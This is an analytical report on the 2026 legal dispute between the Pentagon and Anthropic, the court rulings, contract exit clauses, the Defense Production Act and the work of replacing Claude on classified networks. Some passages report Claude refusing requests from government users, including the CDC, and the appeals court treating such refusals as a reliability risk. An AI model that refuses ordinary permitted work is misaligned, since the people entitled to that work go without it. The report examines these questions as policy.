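The dispute with Anthropic began over such terms. In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

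Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. According to Lin's order, he had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so a cooperative exit was available.

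On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Formal decisions under both statutes followed on March 3. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, contrasted these actions with gradually ending the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels.

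Anthropic sued on March 9. The law firm Jones Walker explained that the company had to bring two cases because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. The challenge to the section 3252 designation and the orders by Trump and Hegseth went to Lin, and the section 4713 challenge went to the D.C. Circuit.

Lin suspended the actions in the California case on March 26, but the appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation, so Anthropic still faced exclusion. The judges acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

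### Judge Lin's ruling of August 27

Hegseth's ban on commercial activity was the easiest part of the case. The government conceded that no statute authorized it and argued that, for this reason, Hegseth could not have meant it literally. Lin answered that the order was unqualified and took effect immediately, and that the department could enforce it by quietly declining to hire contractors that disobeyed.

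Lin then found that the section 3252 designation failed on several grounds. The statute defines supply chain risk in terms of an adversary's sabotage or subversion, which Lin read as covert conduct, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and bargained over them. Neither the record nor the letters to Congress contained any discussion of less intrusive measures. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence.

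In a four-page memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the government did not dispute this. The government's lawyers then relied on the narrower risk that Anthropic might deliver a secretly altered new version. But the department tests each new version and decides whether to install it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings outsiders cannot readily inspect.

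The department's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that this distrust came largely from the company's public criticism, and that the official reasons were a pretext. Michael's memo was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The department probably would not have wanted that deal if it expected sabotage.

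Lin held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. But Lin rejected the claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps.

Lin wrote in the ruling that the Pentagon could choose its AI suppliers freely and could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Ending a contract purely to silence criticism, however, would be unlawful. At the hearing, Lin had asked the government's lawyer whether doing so would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

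### The appeals court's ruling of September 25

The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks, and that these restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an ongoing overseas military operation. The department therefore could not be sure that Claude would work as needed.

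The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation, and that the department had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision. In its brief, Anthropic (2026) said that it received a notice on March 4 but the full determination only on March 19, ten days after it sued. The majority accepted that the department had urgent grounds to act first and hear the company afterwards.

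| Question | Judge Lin, on section 3252 and the wider orders | D.C. Circuit majority, on section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic pose a supply chain risk? | No, because it bargained openly and nothing suggested sabotage | Yes, because Claude might not perform as needed |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond first | Yes, Anthropic could respond afterwards |
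| Outcome | Unlawful | Lawful |

The different wording of the statutes could explain the different answers to the first question. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and a developer can manipulate a product's design without subverting the customer's system. The judges also disagreed about the government's motive, which the wording does not explain. They may have disagreed partly because Lin was also judging the orders by Trump and Hegseth, which went far beyond a purchasing decision and openly attacked the company.

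The judges also seem to have drawn opposite conclusions from the same incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was probably one of the blocked uses the majority had in mind. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor, questioned the use of Claude. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

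The majority's argument is strongest on reliability. A commander has reason to worry about a tool that may refuse an order, even if its maker means no harm. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government, similarly argued that a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical technology can create a risk without intending sabotage.

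But the argument is hard to limit to Anthropic, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. If built-in refusals are enough to justify exclusion, the department could presumably exclude any of them. If the exclusion depends instead on Anthropic's refusal to sign, the law has become a way to enforce contract terms. The ordinary remedy for a failed negotiation is to buy from someone else, as Anthropic's lawyer told the judges in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

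Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. According to its summary, Henderson argued that Anthropic did meet the definition, but that would support the majority, so the summary is presumably missing a "not". If Anthropic fell outside the definition, the department could not use section 4713 against it, however inconvenient the company's terms were. Henderson had already suggested at the May hearing that the department had overreached.

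### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

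Outside lawyers have criticized the ruling on similar grounds. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's words described a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned of new uncertainty for contractors.

The full court had apparently not decided by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the conflict with Lin's ruling gives the judges another reason to rehear this case.

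For now, the Pentagon can use section 4713 to keep Anthropic out of covered contracts and subcontracts. It cannot bar its contractors from using Claude in unrelated business, and the agencies that Lin ruled against cannot rely on Trump's order to drop the company.

Excluding a supplier is also a separate step from ending its contracts. The Clearinghouse reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March, but the government argued in the California case that it had not terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The government's statement is better evidence. The exclusion laws may not cover the July 2025 prototype agreement, because both concern procurement and lawyers generally do not treat other transaction agreements as procurement contracts. The department may therefore need to use that agreement's own exit terms or wait until July 2027.

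### What earlier exclusions cost

The US government had excluded technology suppliers before, but the best-known cases involved foreign companies. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, because Moscow might use it to spy on them. Agencies had 30 days to find the software, 60 days to plan its removal and 90 days to start. In December, Congress banned Kaspersky products throughout the federal government, including the Pentagon, from October 1, 2018, a little over a year after the original order.

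Kaspersky valued its active federal licenses at less than $54,000, about 0.03% of its annual US sales. About 15% of the agencies that reported back had found the software on their systems, so much of the work was searching for it. Other technology companies had built Kaspersky's code into their products. The 2017 order exempted that embedded code, but Congress's ban covered products that Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part", which left agencies and contractors with a much harder search. Kaspersky sued, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the ban in November 2018, ruling that it was a preventive measure and not a punishment.

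Excluding Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, was a much larger job. In August 2018, Congress barred agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and several other Chinese companies, starting a year later. From August 2020, agencies also could not contract with companies that used such equipment as a substantial part of their own systems, even if they used it only for work unrelated to the government. This second ban resembles what Hegseth tried to do with Anthropic, but Congress had authorized it, limited it to particular equipment and given contractors two years to prepare. Even so, the Pentagon needed a temporary waiver when it took effect.

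The best cost figures come from a related program for private telephone and internet companies, many of them small rural carriers. A March 2020 law required them to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment and promised to reimburse them. Congress provided $1.9 billion that December. By 2022, the Federal Communications Commission had put the cost of the approved claims at $4.98 billion, so it could initially cover only about 40% of the carriers' costs. Congress did not provide the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024, and some carriers had delayed the work because they could not pay for it.

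Removing Claude doesn't require work on cell towers, so Kaspersky is the closer comparison on cost. In March 2026, the Pentagon set a 180-day deadline for removing it, about half the time agencies had to remove Kaspersky. But an agency can switch antivirus programs without changing how its analysts work, which is much less true of a model they use to write reports and plan operations.

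## When the company wants to leave

Only the government can terminate a contract for convenience, so a company that wants to leave usually has to wait for the contract to end, as Google did in 2019. Other clauses require the company to keep working until then. Waiting may not be enough, because the government can order a company to accept a contract under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic.

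### The clauses that keep a contractor working

Suppose Corvid is four months into a one-year contract with the Fleet Repair Agency and objects to a new use of its model. Corvid can't count on leaving when the year ends, because if the contract includes the usual option clause, FAR 52.217-9, the agency can add a second year without Corvid's consent.

Even if Corvid believes the agency has broken the contract, the Disputes clause, 52.233-1, requires it to "proceed diligently" with the work until the dispute is resolved, which can take years. The basic version covers disputes "arising under" the contract, meaning those the contract's own clauses can settle, such as one over the price of a change. A stricter version, Alternate I, adds disputes "relating to" the contract, including most claims that the government has broken it. Under the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, officers have long had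 to use the stricter version when continued work is vital to national security. An officer could easily reach that conclusion about a model on classified networks.

If Corvid stops work anyway, the agency can terminate for default under 52.249-8 and charge Corvid for the extra cost of a replacement. Suppose the contract pays $500,000 a month and has eight months left, for a total of $4 million. If a similar service costs the agency $7 million over those months, Corvid owes the $3 million difference and loses the $4 million in revenue. The default also goes into a federal database that contracting officers check before making awards, which might worry a company with many federal customers more than the bill.

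Other kinds of contract leave more room to negotiate.

| | Standard fixed-price contract | Commercial contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the government leave at will? | Yes (52.249-2) | Yes (52.212-4) | Usually |
| Can the company leave at will? | No | Only if the parties agree to it | Only if the parties agree to it |
| Can the government change the work alone? | Yes, within the contract's general scope (52.243-1) | No | Depends on the agreement |
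| Must the company work during a dispute? | Yes (52.233-1) | Yes (52.212-4) | Depends on the agreement |
| What if the company walks out? | Default and replacement costs (52.249-8) | Termination for cause and similar costs (52.212-4) | Depends on the agreement |

Under a commercial contract, Corvid could refuse the new use if the contract specified what the model was for, because the agency can't change the terms alone. The parties can also rewrite the termination paragraph, but the FAR has not let them rewrite the disputes paragraph. So Corvid might negotiate a right to leave on 90 days' notice but still have to keep working if the agency disputed whether that right applied.

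Software companies usually reserve the right to suspend customers that break their usage policies. That right has little effect in sales through the General Services Administration, whose version of the commercial clause forbids suppliers to suspend or revoke the government's access unless the contract allows it. A supplier that suspects a breach must keep providing the service while it pursues its claim. The customer, however, may get additional rights to leave. For example, OpenAI's terms for buyers who go through the reseller Carahsoft let the customer leave on 30 days' notice after an update that materially reduces what the service can do.

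An other transaction agreement can include any exit right that the government will accept. Asking for one has precedent, since DARPA's model terms already let either party leave, but only when the research isn't worth its cost. A developer that objected to how the military was using a successful model would need different grounds.

### Leaving without a default

A company that wants to leave is safest finishing the agreed work and declining any more. It generally has to honor options and orders it has already promised to accept, but it can turn down amendments that need its signature. Anthropic did this in early 2026 when it refused to sign the follow-up to its prototype agreement, The Intercept reported.

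Refusing an amendment normally leaves the old agreement in place. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described Anthropic as content either to continue under its existing contract or to have the Pentagon terminate it.

A company that can't wait can ask to be released from the contract. The contracting officer might agree to a termination in which neither side pays, or give the consent needed for another firm to take over the contract. The company's best offer is usually help with the handover. The agency has some reason to accept, since a supplier that wants to leave is unlikely to send its best engineers. But the agency will want a replacement first.

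The last way out is a serious breach by the government. Ordinary contract law allows a party to stop performing if the other side commits such a breach, and the Court of Claims applied that rule against the government in *Northern Helex Company v. United States* (1972). The Interior Department had failed to pay for helium over many months, and the court held that the supplier did not have to keep delivering it. Misuse of a model is much harder to prove than nonpayment, because the evidence may be classified and the two sides may read the restriction on its use differently. If the company stops work and then loses in court, it will have defaulted on the contract.

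Whether a subcontractor can leave depends on its contract with the prime contractor. The two firms can agree on any terms, but prime contractors often copy the government's clauses into their subcontracts so that a supplier can't quit and leave them unable to fulfill their own contracts.

### Google and Project Maven

Google was a subcontractor when it left Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. It had joined in September 2017 under the prime contractor, ECS Federal. Its share was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, though internal emails suggested the work could grow to $250 million a year.

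Many employees learned of the project only in early 2018. That April, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen reportedly resigned. On June 1, the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but it said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

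Google kept working until the contract ran out, so it did not default, and the Pentagon had nine months to find other suppliers. But Google may not have left the work entirely. In early 2019, Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told employees that another company would take over and might run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud computing service.

Press reports later identified Palantir as the main successor, and Anduril, a defense technology startup, also joined the program. In 2024 Palantir won a contract with a ceiling of $480 million for the software that grew out of Maven. The work therefore continued under other contractors after Google left. The protesters got their employer out of the program with little disruption, partly because Google's share was small and the tools were still at an early stage. An agency whose analysts already relied on a supplier's model every day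 would have much more trouble replacing it on nine months' notice.

Google also stayed out of defense work for less time than the protest suggested. In October 2018 it declined to bid for the JEDI cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. But in December 2022, less than four years after leaving Maven, it won a place on JEDI's replacement. In 2025 it dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work and signed its prototype agreement with the Pentagon. The Intercept found that, under this agreement, Google is to brief the department on adversaries' "AI tactics and techniques" and lead seminars on responsible AI.

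### What OpenAI can do if the Pentagon breaks its limits

OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the February 2026 amendment, that it could terminate its classified agreement early if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract," but did not expect to need to. The page includes several of the contract's clauses, none of which mentions termination.

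OpenAI may still have the right to end the agreement, because contract law usually allows a party to do so after a serious breach even if the text is silent. But it would have to show that the Pentagon had broken a term, and the published terms permit a wide range of uses. They allow "all lawful purposes" and bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so a use that the department's policy allowed would not obviously be a breach.

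OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes can't loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control has no date. If other clauses lock in the rules as they stood then, OpenAI has not published them.

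The limits on surveillance are stronger, partly because of the public reaction. The original deal did not explicitly prohibit collecting Americans' publicly available information, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026). On March 2, OpenAI announced new language that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that the government buys. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the language but not yet signed it. OpenAI would still have to show that any surveillance was intentional under the new wording.

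Outsiders can't check the rest of the contract. The Intercept obtained a version that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then said it was not. OpenAI said it had rejected the phrase and that the final contract did not contain it. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February 27 amendment, which might explain what happens after a violation.

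When asked whether he worried about a later dispute with the Pentagon over what was legal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "Yes, I am," and said the company would take on that fight if it had to.

OpenAI may be able to enforce its limits on use without leaving the contract. It says that the models run only in the cloud, that it controls the safety software around them, and that its own cleared engineers are involved. It could presumably detect and block some forbidden uses. By the two companies' own accounts, OpenAI has more power to interfere during an operation than Anthropic had, so it could face the same accusation if it used those controls in a serious dispute.

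### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Its first title lets the president require companies to accept contracts that promote the national defense and to perform them ahead of other work. The Pentagon uses this power to place priority ratings on roughly 300,000 orders a year. A company has to schedule a rated order ahead of unrated ones and pass the rating on to its suppliers. The government still pays for what it gets. Anyone who willfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

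The government can place a rated order with a company that has no current government contract. If Corvid let its agreement expire, the Fleet Repair Agency could in principle send it a rated order the next day. During a shortage of computing capacity, the order might require Corvid to serve the agency before its commercial customers. That would be a fairly conventional use of the Act, because Corvid would just be supplying its normal product sooner.

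Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a further limit, which requires the president to find that the material is scarce and critical and that the military can't otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. But the statute ties those findings to controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so an order to a single AI developer would probably not need them.

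Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. A December 2025 law extended it from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the next stopgap funding bill, moved the date to December 11. President Trump signed the stopgap in early September, GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. The final law seems to have kept the extension, since the administration was still invoking the Act in October, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

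Congress had not passed another funding bill by November 30, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Senators expected a stopgap bill to last until February or March, and that bill would also have to renew the Act. If the Act lapses, agencies can't sign new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. The law firm Haynes Boone thinks they could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already have a rating.

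A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but allow priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but it had no companion bill in the Senate by mid-August. The new condition might restrain a president less than it seems to, because dozens of declared national emergencies are usually in force at once.

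### Could the Act have forced Anthropic to change Claude?

It was unclear what Hegseth would have ordered Anthropic to do under the Act. The Pentagon might have wanted the existing model without the two contractual restrictions, or it might have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to refuse less. Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether an order was legal depended on what it demanded, and that the statute's ambiguities could favor either side.

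There is a reasonable argument that the government's power under the Defense Production Act extends to contract terms. The Act lets the president require "acceptance and performance" of contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them, and that power would mean little if a supplier could accept an order and then attach any conditions it liked. Claude without the restrictions would also be the same software, so Anthropic would not have to build anything new.

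Anthropic's best reply would be to cite the rule on regular terms of sale. It could argue that a buyer who rejects its published usage policy is refusing its normal terms. The government could point out that Anthropic had already waived most of the policy for the Pentagon, which makes the terms look negotiable. But Anthropic had refused to waive the two restrictions in dispute, so it could fairly call those regular terms.

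Retraining is harder to justify. A version of Claude with fewer safeguards would arguably be a product Anthropic doesn't supply, and Jones Walker said the threat to compel a redesign was probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in US history. The government could answer that Anthropic already makes special models for national security customers, so another variant would be a small step. It could also cite March 2020, when Trump used the Act to direct General Motors, a carmaker, to accept contracts for ventilators. But General Motors was already preparing to make ventilators, so the order doesn't show that the government can force an unwilling company to create a new product.

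Compelled retraining would also raise free speech questions if courts treated a developer's choices about what its model will say as the developer's expression. It might not work either, because a court can order a company to hand over an existing model much more easily than it can make researchers do a good job of training a new one. The Pentagon would probably have had a plausible argument about the contract terms but a weak one about retraining.

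Lawfare reported that by February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the idea of forcing Anthropic to stay in favor of the supply chain risk designation, so no court had to decide the question. Amodei had pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as essential to national security, while the second treated the company as a danger to it. Those claims are easier to reconcile than he suggested, because an agency can depend on a supplier it distrusts. The remedies do conflict, since the designation forced out a company that the first threat would have forced to stay.

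The threat drew criticism from both left and right. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said that Congress had not passed the Act to help Trump and Hegseth "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute argued that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies what the government was willing to do to force changes in their products.

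### Military reliance and commercial freedom

The Pentagon argues against suppliers' conditions on the grounds that commanders, who answer to elected leaders, should decide how to use lawful tools. Hegseth wrote that "America's warfighters will never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech," Bloomberg Law reported. A restriction that seems clear in a contract can become ambiguous during an operation, when nobody has time to ask the company's lawyers. The military also relied on Claude. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used it in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, even after Hegseth's ban.

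Officials also argue that the department offered a fair compromise. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same terms that Anthropic rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. But OpenAI negotiated tighter language on surveillance within days of signing, which suggests that the original terms had left a gap in that area.

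Anthropic's defenders see the dispute as an ordinary failed negotiation. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the department had been happy with Claude under the existing contract, and that its demand for "all lawful use" was the unusual part. A supplier that states its limits before signing gives the customer a chance to buy elsewhere. OpenAI gained a classified contract from the dispute, but it told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk and asked it to offer the same terms to every AI developer.

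The danger to operations depends heavily on when a company refuses. A supplier that cuts off a model during a mission could get people killed, and the duty to keep working during disputes exists largely to prevent such interruptions. A supplier that declines new terms but offers to help with a handover poses much less danger, if the government has time to use that help. Anthropic had made such an offer, but the Pentagon had no replacement ready on its classified networks. That strengthens the Pentagon's case for demanding a long transition, but it does much less to justify demanding that the company sign the new terms.

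## Replacing the software on classified networks

Swapping one AI model for another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American. Yet even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months", Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine. Both can be true because an agency uses more than the model itself. Someone has to provide and approve the computers it runs on, it draws on data from other systems, and staff may have spent months refining its instructions.

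Pentagon officials have also described the job as both hard and easy. In February 2026, a senior official expected Claude to be "an enormous pain" to disentangle, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* (2026) reported that a month later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's CTO, called the disruption "minimal" because the leading models' "workflows are very similar". Neither estimate was neutral, since the February official was justifying a punishment for Anthropic and Michael was defending the decision to remove its model.

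The work looks very different from one layer of the system to the next.

| Layer | What carries over to a new supplier | Who redoes the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nothing | The new developer |
| Hosting | The cloud or data center, if the new model can run there | The cloud company and the new developer |
| Security approval | Approval of the surrounding cloud | The new developer, security officials and each office that uses the model |
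| Data connections | The data, and any links that don't depend on the model | Whoever built the links |
| Prompts and agent workflows | The wording and the ordinary code | The staff and contractors who wrote them |
| Mission testing | The test questions | The agency |
| User habits | Knowledge of the job itself | The users |

### Hosting and security approval

The swap takes minutes only if the new model is already on the network, and in early 2026 most of Claude's rivals were not. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael later explained that he couldn't "just turn on a few other models that easily" because connecting a model to classified systems takes far more work than running it on a public cloud.

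Hosting is quicker if the new developer can use a cloud that the department already pays for. In March 2026, heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reported that Amazon's cloud had begun offering OpenAI's services to US agencies. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing, has templates for setting up approved cloud environments with Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle. These cut setup time from months to weeks, according to Reyes (2025) in *DISA's Cloud Infrastructure as Code accelerates DOD cloud adoption*. But the templates only prepare the environment, so someone still has to install the model and find enough computing power to run it.

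Security approval usually takes longer. DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2025) describes two stages. First, DISA reviews a cloud service against the civilian government's security standards and additional military ones. It can then issue a provisional authorization that offices across the department may rely on until it expires or DISA revokes it. In the second stage, each office must authorize its own use of the service and apply to connect. A new model inside an approved cloud therefore starts partway through the process, but each office that wants to use it may still have to decide separately.

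Estimates of the total time vary, partly because they measure different things. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the security contractor RunSafe, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, also mentioned 18 months, but his figure started with the department's call for proposals and so included choosing a supplier. Stanley said that newer purchasing methods had cut selection from months to days, and called approval a bottleneck that is "really really hard to get around". Katie Arrington, while acting chief information officer, had said that software approval took months or years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

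By Michael's account, the department moved most of its classified work off Claude in about six months, so the longest estimates were too pessimistic for a replacement that senior officials were pushing. An AI strategy from January 2026 may have helped. It created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive approval requirements not set by law, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy also requires developers to be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. A process fast enough to bring in a new version of ChatGPT every few months would also speed up a change of supplier.

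Faster approval is risky because officials may rely too heavily on someone else's review. The DoD Inspector General told the Army, Air Force and Navy in 2023 to re-evaluate their approvals of five systems that used commercial clouds. Approval expertise is also scarce. Second Front, which helps other firms meet the requirements for secure networks, reported a "massive increase in demand" after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*).

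A company can sign an agreement before its model has cleared these steps. The department announced its eight classified-network agreements in May 2026 without saying when the models would be available, and some of the companies were still finalizing their contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The agreements covered networks for secret data and networks for the most highly classified information, and the two have separate security requirements.

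### Data, prompts and agents

A model on a classified network is of limited use until it is connected to the agency's data. If the agency or a separate platform manages those connections, a new model can use them too. If the old developer built them into its own product, someone has to rebuild them, and there is no public estimate of how long that takes. In its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered its components to deliver catalogs of their data, system interfaces and means of access within 30 days, which should at least make the connections easier to find. The strategy also calls for documentation that lets the department replace a component "without prime contractor support", according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Without such documentation, an agency might have to ask the supplier it is replacing how the system works.

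Prompts, the written instructions that staff give a model, are easy to copy to a replacement model but may not work as well with it. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reports that rival models responded differently when the Pentagon gave them the same prompts, and that adjusting the prompts for each model improved the results.

Small differences in accuracy matter more in an agent workflow, where a model carries out a series of steps that each depend on the last. Suppose the Fleet Repair Agency has an eight-step workflow that reads a maintenance log and orders parts. After months of adjustment, Corvid's model gets each step right 99.8% of the time, so about 98% of orders are correct. If a replacement gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, only about 85% of orders are correct (0.98 to the eighth power). The agency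 can probably close much of that gap by rewriting the prompts and adding checks, but it first has to find out which steps are failing.

The Pentagon had built a good deal of this work around Claude. Air Force Times reported that staff had created agents to search large amounts of data, and that developers complained they would lose them. Some staff went back to querying data by hand in Microsoft Excel. Others delayed the change because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. Ordinary code that Claude had written would presumably keep working after the model was gone, but steps that called Claude would not.

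A new model also may not restore everything that users could do before. One official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home could produce as much as four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed the GenAI.mil portal, saying it did not let other software call its models or let the official build agents. But the War Department had already counted hundreds of thousands of agents on the portal in May, so the official may have meant agents that can act in other programs, such as email. Either way, the complaint was about the software around the models, so changing the model again wouldn't fix it.

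### Testing and user habits

An agency also has to find out whether the replacement can do its particular job. At the start of March 2026, the Pentagon began testing models from OpenAI, Google and others with 25 "power users", heavy users of its existing AI tools, in five regional commands. By late May, the senior official who described the tests to The Star still would not share any scores or rankings. Users had resisted the new models less than the department expected, which is useful evidence about whether people will accept a replacement but doesn't show how often it is wrong. The tests also ran on a different platform from the one the military was using for operations against Iran.

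Users' experience with the old model can make them worse at checking the new one. Kahn, who studies people's tendency to trust machines too much, told Scientific American that Claude's users had learned which of its answers needed checking. They might keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Kahn expected a "slightly heightened" risk early on, greatest for the power users who had built the most customized workflows.

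Corvid's model, for example, might make 20 errors in every 1,000 logs, mostly misread part numbers. Staff know to check the part numbers, so they catch 90% of the errors and miss two. A replacement might also make 20 errors, but by confusing one ship's records with another's. If staff catch only 30% of these unfamiliar errors, they miss 14. Seven times as many errors then reach the repair yard, even though the two models are equally accurate. Training can reduce that number, especially if the agency gives users examples of the new model's mistakes from its own tests.

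In March, an IT contractor told Air Force Times that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. The models had improved in between, so both comments may have been accurate at the time. But users can prefer a model without noticing its mistakes, so neither comment addresses Kahn's concern.

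### How a competitive purchase becomes mutual dependence

The economist Oliver Williamson explained in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) why this work changes the relationship between a buyer and a supplier. A buyer may start with many qualified bidders. After it chooses one, both sides often invest in things that are worth little outside their relationship, such as special equipment or staff training. At renewal, other bidders can no longer compete on equal terms, because they and the buyer would have to make those investments again. Williamson called this change from open competition to mutual dependence the "fundamental transformation".

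A previous winner's advantage in the next competition depends on asset specificity. If an agency buys standard laptops, for example, last year's winner has none.

Suppose several developers offer the Fleet Repair Agency a model for about $2 million a year, and Corvid wins. During the first year, the agency connects its logs, adjusts its prompts and trains its staff, while Corvid tunes its model on records that no other customer cares about. At renewal, a rival still offers its model for $2 million, but switching would cost the agency another $1.2 million, so the agency is better off staying with Corvid at any price below $3.2 million for the next year.

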